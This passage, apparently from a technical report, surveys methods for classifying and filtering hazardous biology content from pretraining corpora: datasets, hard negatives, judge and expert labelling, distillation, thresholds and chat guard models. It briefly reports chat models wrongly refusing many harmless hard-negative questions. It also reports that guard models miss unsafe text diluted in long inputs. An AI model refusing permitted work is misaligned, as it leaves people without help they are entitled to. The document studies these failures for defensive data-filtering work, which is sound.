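They kept another 30,337 documents for validation, which guides choices such as the threshold, and 30,330 for the final test. The three parts contain 20,119 forget papers in total (own arithmetic). The dataset description doesn't explain what happened to the other 4,334.

The team made three rewrites of every forget paper and of a sample of the general biology papers: a lecture transcript, a multiple-choice exam and an article. For the lecture and the article, they prompted the model to keep all technical terms, numbers and statistical findings, and to explain complex ideas. The lecture also had to have a conversational tone, rhetorical questions and slide cues. The exam had to test technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. Each prompt included examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

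It isn't entirely clear which model did the rewriting. It is Llama 3.1 8B in the paper's description of the dataset, but the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in the paper's list of prompts and in O'Brien and colleagues' blog post. This could matter because a small model is more likely to drop or garble technical details.

All versions of a paper, such as the original and a lecture version, went into the same part of the dataset. If the original were in the training part and the lecture in the test part, the classifier could recognise the lecture's subject and findings from training, and the test would overstate how well it handles new documents. A milder form of this problem can still occur when two different papers describe similar work and end up in different parts.

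The rewrites may have introduced a misleading clue. Because the team rewrote every forget paper but only some of the harmless ones, 71% of the rewrites in the training set are positive, compared with 21% of the original labelled texts. A classifier could reduce its training error a little by treating the rewriting model's style as a sign of hazard. Rewriting the same proportion of harmless papers as forget papers would have avoided this difference.

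O'Brien and colleagues adjusted a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B until it performed well on the validation set, then used the model to label about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged. Across training, validation and test, it labelled 8,538 of 74,865 documents positive, or 11.4% (own arithmetic). These documents make the training set more like the corpus, but only the part that the word list catches. Hazardous web pages with fewer than two listed terms could not enter the sample, so the classifier could not learn from them.

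The team also used WMDP's text on other fields, including offensive cybersecurity, physics, economics and law, as negatives. This should help the classifier distinguish hazardous biology from technical writing in general. But it also means that instructions for breaking into a computer count as harmless, so a developer who wanted one classifier for several kinds of hazard would have to relabel such text.

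Forget papers and rewrites of them make up 90% of the positives in the training set (own arithmetic). The choices of WMDP's question writers therefore shaped most of what the classifier learned to flag. They also shaped the test of the finished language models, because the team measured proxy knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. A filter trained on the papers behind a set of questions has an advantage on those questions and may do less well on dangerous knowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover.

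### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a harmless document that closely resembles a hazardous one, such as an ordinary virology paper, laboratory safety guidance or a news report about an outbreak. If the positives in a training set were about virology and the negatives were only about sport and cookery, a classifier could label every example correctly by flagging anything about viruses. It would then remove many harmless medical documents from a real corpus. Including hard negatives trains the classifier to separate hazardous documents from harmless ones on the same subject.

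Most of the judge-labelled web documents in the *Deep Ignorance* set are hard negatives, since the word list flagged all of them but the judge labelled 89% harmless (own arithmetic). They also make the test stricter. Of the documents that the word list flagged, 58% were positive when the test contained only the WMDP papers and their rewrites, and 44% were positive after the team added the web documents.

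The classifier still made mistakes on news. At the low threshold the team chose for the annealing data, the filter removed a report on oil prices that mentioned Covid and an encyclopaedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues found that non-technical text about the pandemic was a common source of false alarms, probably in part because the threshold was low. The judge may also have labelled some similar reports as positive. Adding more negatives of this type, checked by a person, would take little effort to try.

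Developers can also write hard negatives on purpose. For *SciHazard*, a benchmark of dangerous science questions, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made 600 harmless questions by reusing the alarming vocabulary of harmful ones and changing the aim to defence, detection or emergency response. Among 19 standard chat models, the share of these questions wrongly refused ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Refusing a question differs from labelling a document, but a range this wide is a reason to test any prospective judge on hard negatives before using its labels.

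The same technique could work for documents. A model could rewrite a hazardous paper as guidance on detecting the hazard, giving the classifier two texts with similar vocabulary but different labels. Someone would have to check that the new text was harmless, because a faithful guide to detection may repeat much of the original.

### Choosing which documents to label

Labelling random documents is the simplest way to build a training set, but it wastes nearly all of the effort. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one positive on average and has a 37% chance of containing none (own arithmetic). Finding 1,000 positives would take about a million labels.

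A preliminary filter makes finding positive examples much more efficient. O'Brien and colleagues labelled only documents that the word list had flagged, and about one in nine was positive. At the estimated prevalence of 1%, they would have needed to label almost 900,000 random documents to find as many positives (own arithmetic).

Developers can also use active learning, which means labelling the documents for which the classifier's predictions are least certain. They train a first classifier on the labels they have, score a large pool of unlabelled documents, label the ones with scores near the decision boundary, and retrain.

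A simple case shows why active learning works. Suppose all documents lie on a line from least to most hazardous, and a developer wants to find the point where removal should begin. Labelling the middle document shows which half contains the point, and each further label in the middle of the remaining range halves it again. Random labels help only when they fall close to the point. According to *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a page of MIT course notes, the error after *n* labels can in theory shrink in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ with active learning and 1/*n* with random sampling. Ignoring constant factors, reducing the error to one in 1,000 would take about 10 well-chosen labels or 1,000 random ones (own arithmetic).

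Real documents don't lie on a line, and labels near the boundary are often wrong, so the gain in practice will be smaller. Retraining a large model after every label would also take too much compute, so developers usually select documents in batches.

Google has used a version of this method that reserves experts for difficult cases. In the summary by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a language model first labels a large pool. Clustering then finds groups in which positive and negative labels overlap, and only these documents go to experts. The developers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process, tracking how closely the model agrees with the experts. The post reports up to 10,000 times less training data with no loss of performance, though a CBRN filter might gain much less.

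The main weakness of boundary sampling is that the choice of documents to label depends on the current classifier's scores. If the classifier confidently gives a low score to a hazardous document in an unfamiliar format, the document is far from the boundary and nobody will label it. A developer can reduce this risk by also labelling documents from many sources and some that the classifier scored as safe.

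### Expert labels and model labels

Expert labelling is slow. Li, Xiong and colleagues had three PhD candidates with relevant expertise rate model answers to 173 dangerous science questions. The raters checked facts and worked out what each answer would let someone do and what obstacles would remain. This took an average of 1.47 hours per answer, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. At 1.47 hours each, labelling the 74,865 web documents in the *Deep Ignorance* set would take one person about 110,000 hours, or 55 years of full-time work (own arithmetic, at 2,000 hours a year). A yes-or-no label would be faster, but even at five minutes per document the job would take three years. For comparison, the labelling by Llama 3.3 70B used about 0.14% as much computing as training one of the *Deep Ignorance* language models (own arithmetic).

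Experts also disagree. There seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how often experts agree on which dual-use documents belong in a pretraining corpus. The nearest substitute is the set of expert ratings in *SciHazard*, where agreement on a single score for overall harm was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, which is interpreted much like Cohen's kappa). Agreement was much higher on two narrower questions, at 0.81 for whether someone could carry out the instructions and 0.77 for how much the answer added to what was publicly available.

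Experts probably score documents differently because they weigh practical detail and severity differently. One may give a high score to detailed instructions for something minor, while another may reserve high scores for serious weapons, even when the details are missing. A developer who wants consistent labels should probably ask about practical detail and severity separately, then combine the answers with a fixed rule. The question about added knowledge would need rewording, since most pretraining text is already public. It could instead ask how hard the same information would be to find elsewhere or assemble from scattered sources.

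Separate questions helped models as well. Li, Xiong and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.55 when it rated practical detail directly, and rose to 0.76 when it worked through a checklist of what usable instructions would need to contain, using retrieved evidence. The experts' average agreement with one another was 0.82. A well-designed judge can therefore come close to the experts on this question, although the checklist takes more computing than a direct rating.

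Judges may also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five language models labelled 3,133 prompts according to whether they asked for working malicious code or for security knowledge. All five agreed on 69.3% of the prompts. Much of the remainder was due to judges returning errors, and the judges were unanimous on 87% of the prompts that had five valid labels (own arithmetic). This is high, but models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, and a majority vote would preserve them.

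What matters most for training is whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. A small classifier trained on a judge's labels, often called a student, learns to predict what the judge would answer. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that document *x* is hazardous, and suppose the judge gives the wrong label at random with probability *ε*. With enough examples, the student's score approaches

score(*x*) = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*h*(*x*).

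If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, a clearly hazardous document scores 0.9 and a clearly harmless one scores 0.1. The errors narrow the range of scores but keep the documents in the right order as long as the error rate *ε* is below one half, so a suitable threshold still separates them.

Now suppose the judge labels every news report about an outbreak as hazardous and makes no other mistakes. The student will score these reports near 1, the same as a real hazard, and no threshold can separate the two. More labels from the same judge won't help. Mendu and colleagues' judge made a similar mistake with pages that only reported hateful or violent incidents. Li, Xiong and colleagues found other kinds of mistakes in judges. When they added safety warnings to harmful answers without changing the content, scores from one established grading method fell by 54%. Judges that gave a single overall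 score barely changed it when key values were altered so that a procedure would no longer work.

A test set labelled by the judge can't reveal such errors, because it counts the student as correct for repeating them. In the *Deep Ignorance* test set, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 25% of the documents (own arithmetic), and for these the test measures agreement with Llama. Expert labels for a few hundred of these web documents would show how often Llama was wrong and on which kinds of text. This would take much less work than labelling the whole set, and is probably the best use of the experts' time.

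## Training small classifiers on those labels

Running a judge on a whole corpus takes too much compute, but a developer can have it label a sample and then train a much smaller model to give the same labels. This is called distillation, with the judge as the teacher and the smaller model as the student.

### Distillation step by step

1. The developer runs the judge on a sample of documents and stores its labels. Expert labels can go into the same set.
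2. The developer trains the student on most of these documents and holds the rest back.
3. The developer scores the held-back documents with the student and picks a threshold.
4. The developer runs the student on the whole corpus. Documents above the threshold leave the corpus or go on to a further check.

In step 2, the student reads a document and outputs a score *q* between 0 and 1. A loss function measures how far the score is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the loss smaller. The usual choice is cross-entropy. With a hard label *y*, which is 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless, it is

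loss = −[*y* log *q* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*)].

For a document labelled hazardous, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 (own arithmetic), so confident mistakes affect training most.

A developer can also train on the judge's probability *p* that the document is hazardous:

loss = −[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)].

This loss is smallest when the student's score equals the judge's probability. Training on hard labels and training on probabilities differ most for borderline documents. Suppose the judge gives a document a probability of 0.55 and the student currently scores it 0.6. Training on the hard label, which is 1, pushes the score up, while training on the probability pushes it down slightly. The size of the push is proportional to the gap between score and target, which is 0.4 for the hard label and 0.05 for the probability (own arithmetic).

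Probabilities should help most when labels are few or many documents are borderline, because a hard label erases the difference between 0.55 and 0.99. They should help less when the judge reasons before it answers, since Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes scores towards the extremes. They don't correct the judge's systematic errors. If the developer can't see the judge's token probabilities, they can run several phrasings of the prompt and use the share of "hazardous" verdicts as *p*. These are only expectations, because the projects described below all trained on fixed labels or whole-number grades.

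Rare positives cause a further difficulty. When most training documents are harmless, a student can reach a low average loss by scoring nearly everything low. Developers often respond by multiplying the loss on positives by a weight *w*. Take a group of documents that the student cannot tell apart, and let *h* be the share of them that is hazardous. Ordinary training moves their score towards *h*, while weighted training moves it towards

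*q* = *wh* / (*wh* + 1 − *h*).

If hazardous examples get a weight of 100 in training, a document with a 1% chance of being hazardous scores about 0.5 (own calculation). The classifier then flags more documents at any given threshold, but its score can no longer be read as the probability that a document is hazardous.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They had Llama Guard 3 8B, a chat-safety classifier, label about 97,000 prompts, and trained six small students on the labels. Each category's weight was the square root of its ratio of negatives to positives, capped at 12. When they trained one of the students without weights, its recall on harmful prompts fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and its false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. They call weighting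 the only decisive ingredient of their recipe. But they kept the threshold at 0.5 in both runs, and lowering it for the unweighted student might have recovered much of the lost recall.

### FineWeb-Edu as a template

Developers first used distillation at this scale to find good text. Penedo and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the Llama 3 and Phi-3 teams had used it for unpublished corpora. Penedo's team used it to build FineWeb-Edu, a public subset of educational pages from the FineWeb corpus.

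The teacher, Llama 3 70B, rated 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt had it award points one criterion at a time, which worked better than the other formats the team tried. It also told the model to focus on school-level knowledge, because otherwise it might have favoured research papers. The student was an existing encoder with a linear layer on top, and the team trained only the linear layer, with 20 passes over 410,000 of the pages. They used the other 50,000 for validation. They rounded the student's output to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more. At this threshold, the student had an F1 score of 82%.

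That figure treats Llama's ratings as correct, so it measures how well the classifier agrees with Llama, not whether the pages are educational. Better evidence comes from the language models that the team trained on the filtered data. After training on 350 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, and one trained on ordinary FineWeb scored 33%.

A hazard filter can follow the same steps, but hazardous pages are too rare to collect by random sampling. That worked for FineWeb-Edu because good pages were common enough. It kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9% (own arithmetic). Misses also matter more for a hazard filter, because a hazardous page it overlooks stays in the corpus, while a quality filter that overlooks a good page only makes the corpus slightly smaller.

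The rounded scale also gives a developer few thresholds to choose from. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a report on another web corpus, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many (own arithmetic). A hazard filter would need finer control, which the developer could get by not rounding the score.

### What each kind of student can represent

Bag-of-words models such as fastText need very little compute. fastText turns each word and each pair of adjacent words into a short list of numbers, averages these lists over the document and applies a linear layer to the average. It can learn that certain terms are common in hazardous documents, but it can't represent how one sentence relates to another. It therefore gives similar scores to a laboratory protocol and a warning about that protocol if they use the same vocabulary.

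*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a web corpus with labels for subject, page type and quality, compares a small classifier with a large language model at finding mathematics pages. The team trained a simple fastText model and tested it on pages from trusted mathematics sites. The model found 98.5% of these pages at a threshold that kept 47.9% of all web pages. At a stricter threshold, it kept 3.8% of the web but found only 74.6% of the trusted pages. Filtering by subject labels from a 32-billion-parameter language model found 98.0% of the trusted pages while keeping only 0.5% of the web. The team did not use known methods for improving fastText, so a well-tuned version would probably do better.

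One of the six students that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained was also word-based. On their main test, its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for seven harm categories, was 0.529, the highest of the six and not far below the teacher's 0.556. But that test contained only harmful prompts. The same student wrongly flagged 25.2% of 600 harmless prompts, many of them chosen because they resemble harmful ones. A developer who tested it without such hard negatives would have seen little reason to use a larger model.

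A linear head on frozen embeddings can recognise a paraphrase because passages with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from a whole passage. The head computes a weighted sum of these numbers, so it can use only distinctions already present in the embeddings. If the embeddings mainly reflect subject matter, instructions for making a weapon and a news story about that weapon may get similar ones, and the head may be unable to separate them. However, a developer can store the embeddings and train a new head whenever the policy changes, without running the encoder over the corpus again.

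Fine-tuning the whole encoder changes the embedding itself, so the student can learn distinctions that the original encoder did not capture, such as whether a text contains usable detail. It can also learn accidental clues, such as the style of the model that rewrote most of the positives in O'Brien and colleagues' training set. In the comparison by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, a fine-tuned encoder with 66 million parameters wrongly flagged 10.3% of the harmless prompts, and one with 22 million parameters wrongly flagged 20.7%.

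Small generative models write their labels as text, so they can label many categories in one answer and write something useful before the label. Ferrao and colleagues found that models trained to describe the user's aim and then give the label had clearly higher F1 scores on chat prompts than models trained to give the label alone. Given what Chegini and colleagues found about reasoning, this advantage may not hold when false alarms have to be very rare. The main disadvantage of generative models is that they are slow, because they generate answers one token at a time.

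The 0.5-billion-parameter generative student had the fewest false alarms in the six-student comparison. It flagged 3.8% of the harmless prompts, while its teacher flagged 4.8%. It also caught fewer harmful prompts than the 66-million-parameter encoder (70.8% against 77.1%). All the students used a threshold of 0.5, and part of the difference may be that this was a stricter cutoff for the generative student. A fairer comparison would set each student's threshold to give the same false-positive rate.

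Difficult policies may need larger students. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police incident logs, describes students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels. On a test set of deliberately hard cases, the largest did substantially better than the other two. Incident logs differ from web pages, but classifying either requires a model to interpret a situation as well as recognise terms.

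### Later projects

The *Essential-Web v1.0* team distilled twelve kinds of label at once, including subject, page type, reasoning depth and technical correctness. To choose the teacher, they measured how closely several models agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a variant of Cohen's kappa. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.80, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.74, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.70, and Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.53. The team picked the 32B model because it ran much faster than DeepSeek-V3. It also scored higher than the 72B model, so size alone is a poor basis for choosing a teacher.

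The student model had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 82 billion tokens of labelled documents, though training on 12 billion gave similar agreement. Its average kappa was 0.71 on random pages and 0.73 on science pages, only slightly below the teacher's. The difference between student and teacher varied widely by label. On random pages, agreement about errors left over from text extraction fell from 0.74 for the teacher to 0.27 for the student, while agreement about technical correctness rose from 0.52 to 0.72. A student can improve on its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are partly random. Because results can vary this much between labels, a developer who distils a policy on several kinds of weapon should measure agreement for each kind separately.

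Much of the student's speed came from shorter inputs and outputs. Replacing the 32B model with the small one made labelling only 3.6 times faster. Shortening the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another 10 times faster, and removing the written instructions from the input made it another 1.4 times faster. Without those instructions, the student has to learn the policy from the labels alone.

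*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to harmful text in general. Its scale runs from 0 for safe text to 5 for content such as hate speech or instructions for illegal acts, and even mild profanity can score 1. The paper describes its training set inconsistently. It mentions 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 in one place, but elsewhere lists 30,000 web pages and 9,000 examples from toxic sources, labelled by GPT-4o-mini. It also describes the encoder both as frozen and as fully fine-tuned.

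Unlike Penedo and colleagues, this team treated the six grades as separate classes, which worked better than predicting a number and rounding it. They first trained only the new classification layer, because its random starting weights could otherwise have damaged what the encoder had learned. For the larger encoders, they gave unsafe examples a weight of 100.

Larger encoders did not always have higher recall. One with 434 million parameters found 88.5% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had graded 1 or higher, compared with 77.5% for a 137-million-parameter encoder from the same family. Recall on the more serious pages, those graded 3 or higher, matters most for a hazard filter, and there the larger encoder found 65.6% and the smaller one 68.2%.

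Maini and colleagues finally combined the smaller encoder with a prompted 7-billion-parameter model and used the higher of the two scores. Recall on pages graded 1 or higher rose to 95.4%, but the F1 score across all six grades fell from 0.41 to 0.36, partly because the combination gave safe pages high grades more often. They accepted this because they mainly wanted to keep unsafe pages out.

The table compares these classifiers with the one from *Deep Ignorance*, the only one of the five built to find hazardous knowledge.

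| Project | Teacher | Student | Labelled examples | Agreement | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Linear head on a frozen encoder | 460,000 pages | F1 of 0.82 against the teacher | Quality only |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Qwen2.5 32B | Generative model, 0.5 billion parameters | 82 billion tokens of documents | Kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 against two other models | Subject and quality only |
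| Maini and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4 | Encoder, 137 million parameters | 10,000 or 39,000 | Recall of 0.77 against the teacher, at a cut of 1 | General harm |
| da Cruz Filho and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B | Six students, the largest with 0.5 billion parameters | About 97,000 prompts | Macro-F1 of 0.44 to 0.53 on independent labels (teacher 0.56) | General harm, with weapons inside one category |
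| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP's labels and Llama 3.3 70B | Encoder, ModernBERT-Large | 198,184 documents | None given with the training details | Hazards: proxy knowledge in biology |

The projects can't be ranked by their agreement figures, because each figure measures something different. The test for the students in the CPU recipe was stricter, because no teacher had labelled it. On that test, the teacher, Llama Guard, missed 26% of the harmful prompts. The test labels are limited too, because the team converted them from other benchmarks' categories and did not check the conversion against human judgement.

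### The Deep Ignorance classifier

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of ModernBERT-Large, a recent encoder, and added a layer that outputs one score for proxy knowledge. They trained for one pass through the data in batches of 64 documents, which comes to about 3,100 updates (own arithmetic). The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.0001 and fell steadily.

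Training for a single pass over the data limits how much a classifier can memorise, but this one was trained on much of the same content four times because the data included three rewrites of each forget paper.

The team first tried BERT, an older encoder, and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text. ModernBERT did better than both. The team thinks this is probably because it can read 8,192 tokens at once, far more than the older models, but they did not test this separately, and ModernBERT is newer in other respects too. They did little tuning of the training settings, to avoid fitting the classifier too closely to their validation data, so a better classifier of the same size may be possible.

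### How developers choose a threshold

If misses are the main concern, a developer can start with a target recall. With 1,000 held-back hazardous documents, a threshold just above the 50th-lowest score would catch 95% of them. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for only 100 documents (own arithmetic). The developer then applies the threshold to a random sample of the corpus to see how much text it would remove.

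Others set a budget for how much text to remove. *DETER* used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. The classifier only has to put documents in roughly the right order. But the budget has no fixed relation to the amount of targeted text, so it may be too large and remove harmless documents, or too small and leave targeted ones behind.

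The most informative way to choose a threshold is to filter the data at several thresholds, train a language model on each filtered set, and compare the models. This method also takes the most compute. Penedo and colleagues used it before settling on a threshold of 3.

Data for choosing a threshold should include harmless documents as well as harmful ones, and some of the harmless documents should be hard negatives. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept every threshold at 0.5 because the prompts they had set aside for tuning were all harmful. Lowering the threshold would only have seemed to improve results on those prompts, since there were no harmless ones to flag by mistake.

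When scores are true probabilities, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Removing a document with a probability *h* of being hazardous has an expected cost of (1 − *h*) × *F*, where *F* is the cost of a false alarm. Keeping it has an expected cost of *h* × *M*, where *M* is the cost of a miss. Removal is the better choice when

*h* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and about 0.05 if a miss is 20 times as bad (own arithmetic).

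### Why the cut was 0.0105 instead of 0.5

O'Brien and colleagues say they chose a low threshold because it removed about 5% of the annealing data and because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. If the classifier's scores were true probabilities, this threshold would be right for a developer who considered a miss about 94 times as bad as a false alarm (own arithmetic). That preference is strong but not absurd for weapons-related knowledge, because a model can learn hazardous information from one missed document, while losing one biology page matters little.

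The scores probably weren't calibrated probabilities. If they were, about 30% of the documents that scored 0.3, for example, would be hazardous. Neural classifiers often give scores too close to 0 or 1 after fine-tuning, and the team's description of this one mentions no step to correct that. A document that should score 0.1 might then get 0.01, so the threshold would be less extreme than it looks. Thresholds from different projects are also hard to compare, because two classifiers can give the same documents quite different scores. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939, but that number alone doesn't show that their filter was more lenient.

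Because the team considered misses worse than false alarms, class imbalance is a further reason to set the threshold below 0.5. The judge labelled only about 11% of the web pages in the training set hazardous, so a page with no clear signs either way should score around 0.11. A hazardous page with weak signs could easily score below 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 would keep it. Imbalance alone doesn't justify a lower threshold, because a calibrated score already takes it into account.

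O'Brien and colleagues do not mention calibration or imbalance as reasons for their threshold, and they could have reached a similar one from the 5% figure alone. Having experts label a few hundred documents with scores between 0.0105 and 0.5 would be a more direct check. About 31% of the annealing documents that the word list flagged score in this range (own arithmetic). The team could raise the threshold and keep more ordinary biology if almost none of the labeled documents were hazardous, but if many were, even 0.0105 might be too high.

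## Reusing classifiers built for chat safety

Many developers already use a classifier to screen their chatbots' conversations for dangerous content. Running it on pretraining data would save them the work of collecting labels and training a new model. But the classifier was trained on short exchanges between a user and an assistant, and some of what it learned doesn't apply to web pages.

### What a chat classifier learns

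Meta's Llama Guard established the design for open chat-safety classifiers, often called guard models. It is a language model fine-tuned to read a list of hazard categories followed by a conversation. According to da Cruz Filho and colleagues, it answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories that the text violates. Other guard models, such as ShieldGemma and WildGuard, use the same design with different base models. Most guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters.

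Chat safety labels describe a request, a reply, or both. *WildGuard* (2024) used GPT-4 to classify exchanges by whether an assistant should answer the request, whether it answered or refused, and, if it didn't refuse, whether the reply was harmful. Only the last question makes sense for a web page, and even it normally concerns a reply to a particular request.

### How web pages differ from chats

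Five differences could cause errors:

- A web page has no requester. In a chat, the wording of a request is evidence of what the user wants. An article on how locks work could interest a locksmith or a burglar, and nothing in it shows which one is reading.
- Many web pages describe events without instructing anyone. A newspaper report on a gas leak at a factory may name the gas and list the injuries, but it doesn't explain how to do anything.
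- A web document can run to thousands of words, while most chat training examples are short. A long town history may have only one paragraph on a wartime munitions factory.
- Chat categories often bundle weapons with other crimes. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues put weapons, including CBRN weapons, in one category with violent acts, partly because public training data on weapons was thin. A report on a pub brawl could get a high score in that category.
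- Chat training data contains many refusals. A guard model may learn that "I can't help with that" marks a safe reply. A bread recipe contains no such phrase, so the model has to recognise it as safe in some other way.

The effect of length has the best evidence. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took safe and unsafe prompts and replies from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one inside harmless Wikipedia text, producing inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. On average, the share of unsafe texts caught fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The table shows six of the models.

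| Guard model | Unsafe texts caught at 256 words | At 1,024 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words | Safe texts wrongly flagged at 4,096 words (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% | 14% |
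| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 20% |

At 1,024 words, which is not unusually long for a web page, Llama Guard 3 had already lost over 40% of its recall (own arithmetic). Some models also stopped giving usable answers. At the greatest length, a program could not parse about 40% of WildGuard's outputs, and the researchers counted these as errors.

Most of the loss in recall came from dilution. Average recall fell from 76% to 25% when the team padded the unsafe text with Wikipedia text, but only from 85% to 68% when they padded it with copies of itself. A long page with one hazardous paragraph resembles the Wikipedia case, while a paper that is hazardous throughout resembles the case with copies. Scoring a document in pieces reduces the problem. But the inserted texts were chat prompts and replies, so the study doesn't show how well guard models recognise a hazardous scientific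 paper of any length.

### Four ways to adapt a guard model

A developer can present the document as an assistant's reply to a neutral request such as "Write a web page." The document is more like a reply than a request because it conveys information. In *LongGuard*, when the unsafe text made up at least half of the input, the models caught 83.5% of unsafe replies and 73.7% of unsafe prompts. This only weakly supports presenting documents as replies, since the two groups contained different texts. The invented request has to be neutral because mentioning a weapon, for example, would suggest an intent not expressed in the document.

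The developer can also rewrite the policy. Llama Guard's categories are part of its prompt, so the developer can replace the standard list with a definition of hazardous CBRN knowledge. Mendu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the categories with Llama Guard 3 on short texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Its F1 score was 0.66 with its own categories, 0.68 with detailed descriptions of the dataset's categories, and 0.70 after the team added two examples per category. These small gains are consistent with Alloula and colleagues' finding that judges change few of their verdicts when a safety policy changes.

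A developer who uses the model's score instead of its verdict can choose the threshold. If the model scores each category separately, the developer can also ignore irrelevant categories, though this helps only if weapons have their own category. MLCommons AILuminate, the public standard that da Cruz Filho and colleagues started from, lists weapons separately. Chen, Wu and Hu found that adding harmless text narrowed the gap between a model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe", so a threshold that works for short pages may miss hazards in long ones.

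Changing a classifier's threshold can't teach it new distinctions. Mendu and colleagues ran HateBERT, a hate-speech encoder, on web pages covering five kinds of harm. Its F1 score was 0.39 with the threshold lowered to 0.05, and 0.81 after they retrained it on labelled web pages. Much of this gain must come from learning kinds of harm other than hate speech, so a guard model with broader training would probably gain less. Still, retraining on documents is the only one of the four adaptations that can address all five differences.

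### Separating discussion from promotion

Retraining a classifier on documents involves labelling them, and Mendu and colleagues argue that labelling pages only as safe or toxic confuses harmful pages with useful discussion of harm. For example, a tool with only these two classes can flag a medical article on suicide prevention because of its keywords. Their own scheme therefore separates topical pages, which discuss harm, from toxic ones, and reserves "safe" for pages unrelated to the listed harms. Two experts who labelled pages this way agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77.

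The team prompted GPT-4 Omni with instructions for distinguishing discussion from promotion and with worked examples, and asked it to reason before answering. They used the model to label three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl and two cleaned corpora, C4 and FineWeb.

| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

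A filter that flagged both classes would remove 14.5% of FineWeb's pages, nearly four times as many as one that flagged only toxic pages (own arithmetic). The distinction between the classes matters more in the cleaned corpora because they contain more news, health and legal pages, which often discuss harm. These figures are based on the prompt's labels, so they include its errors.

The team then distilled the prompt into HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters. It is a fine-tuned version of Longformer, an encoder designed for long text. Doubling the maximum input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 score from 0.83 to 0.85. HarmFormer has five output layers, one for each kind of harm, and each labels the text as safe, topical or toxic. A history of a riot can therefore be topical for violence and safe for the other four. The size of the training set is unclear because the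 team selected 258,000 pages, but the three parts they describe add up to 281,000 (own arithmetic).

HarmFormer's score of 0.85 measures its agreement with the prompt's labels on toxic pages. Agreement was 0.91 for sexual content, 0.76 for illegal activities and 0.51 for hate and violence. Most false alarms were pages that only report an incident. The prompt also wrongly flags such pages, and HarmFormer seems to have learned this mistake from the prompt's labels.

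Mendu and colleagues also compared their classifiers with two existing moderation tools. Perspective API is designed for short comments, so they split web pages into 500-character pieces and used the highest score.

| Classifier | F1 on web pages labelled by experts | Precision on OpenAI's dataset | Recall on OpenAI's dataset | F1 on OpenAI's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
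| Llama Guard 3, own categories | Not reported | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3, new categories and examples | Not reported | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| HarmFormer | Not reported | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Prompted GPT-4 Omni | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

HarmFormer did slightly better than Llama Guard on OpenAI's dataset, even though the dataset's short texts should favour a chat classifier. But the comparison didn't test Llama Guard on whole web pages, the case that matters most for filtering pretraining data. The team also left training a language model on the filtered data to future work. A developer building a CBRN filter could reuse the three classes and the training method, but would need new labels.

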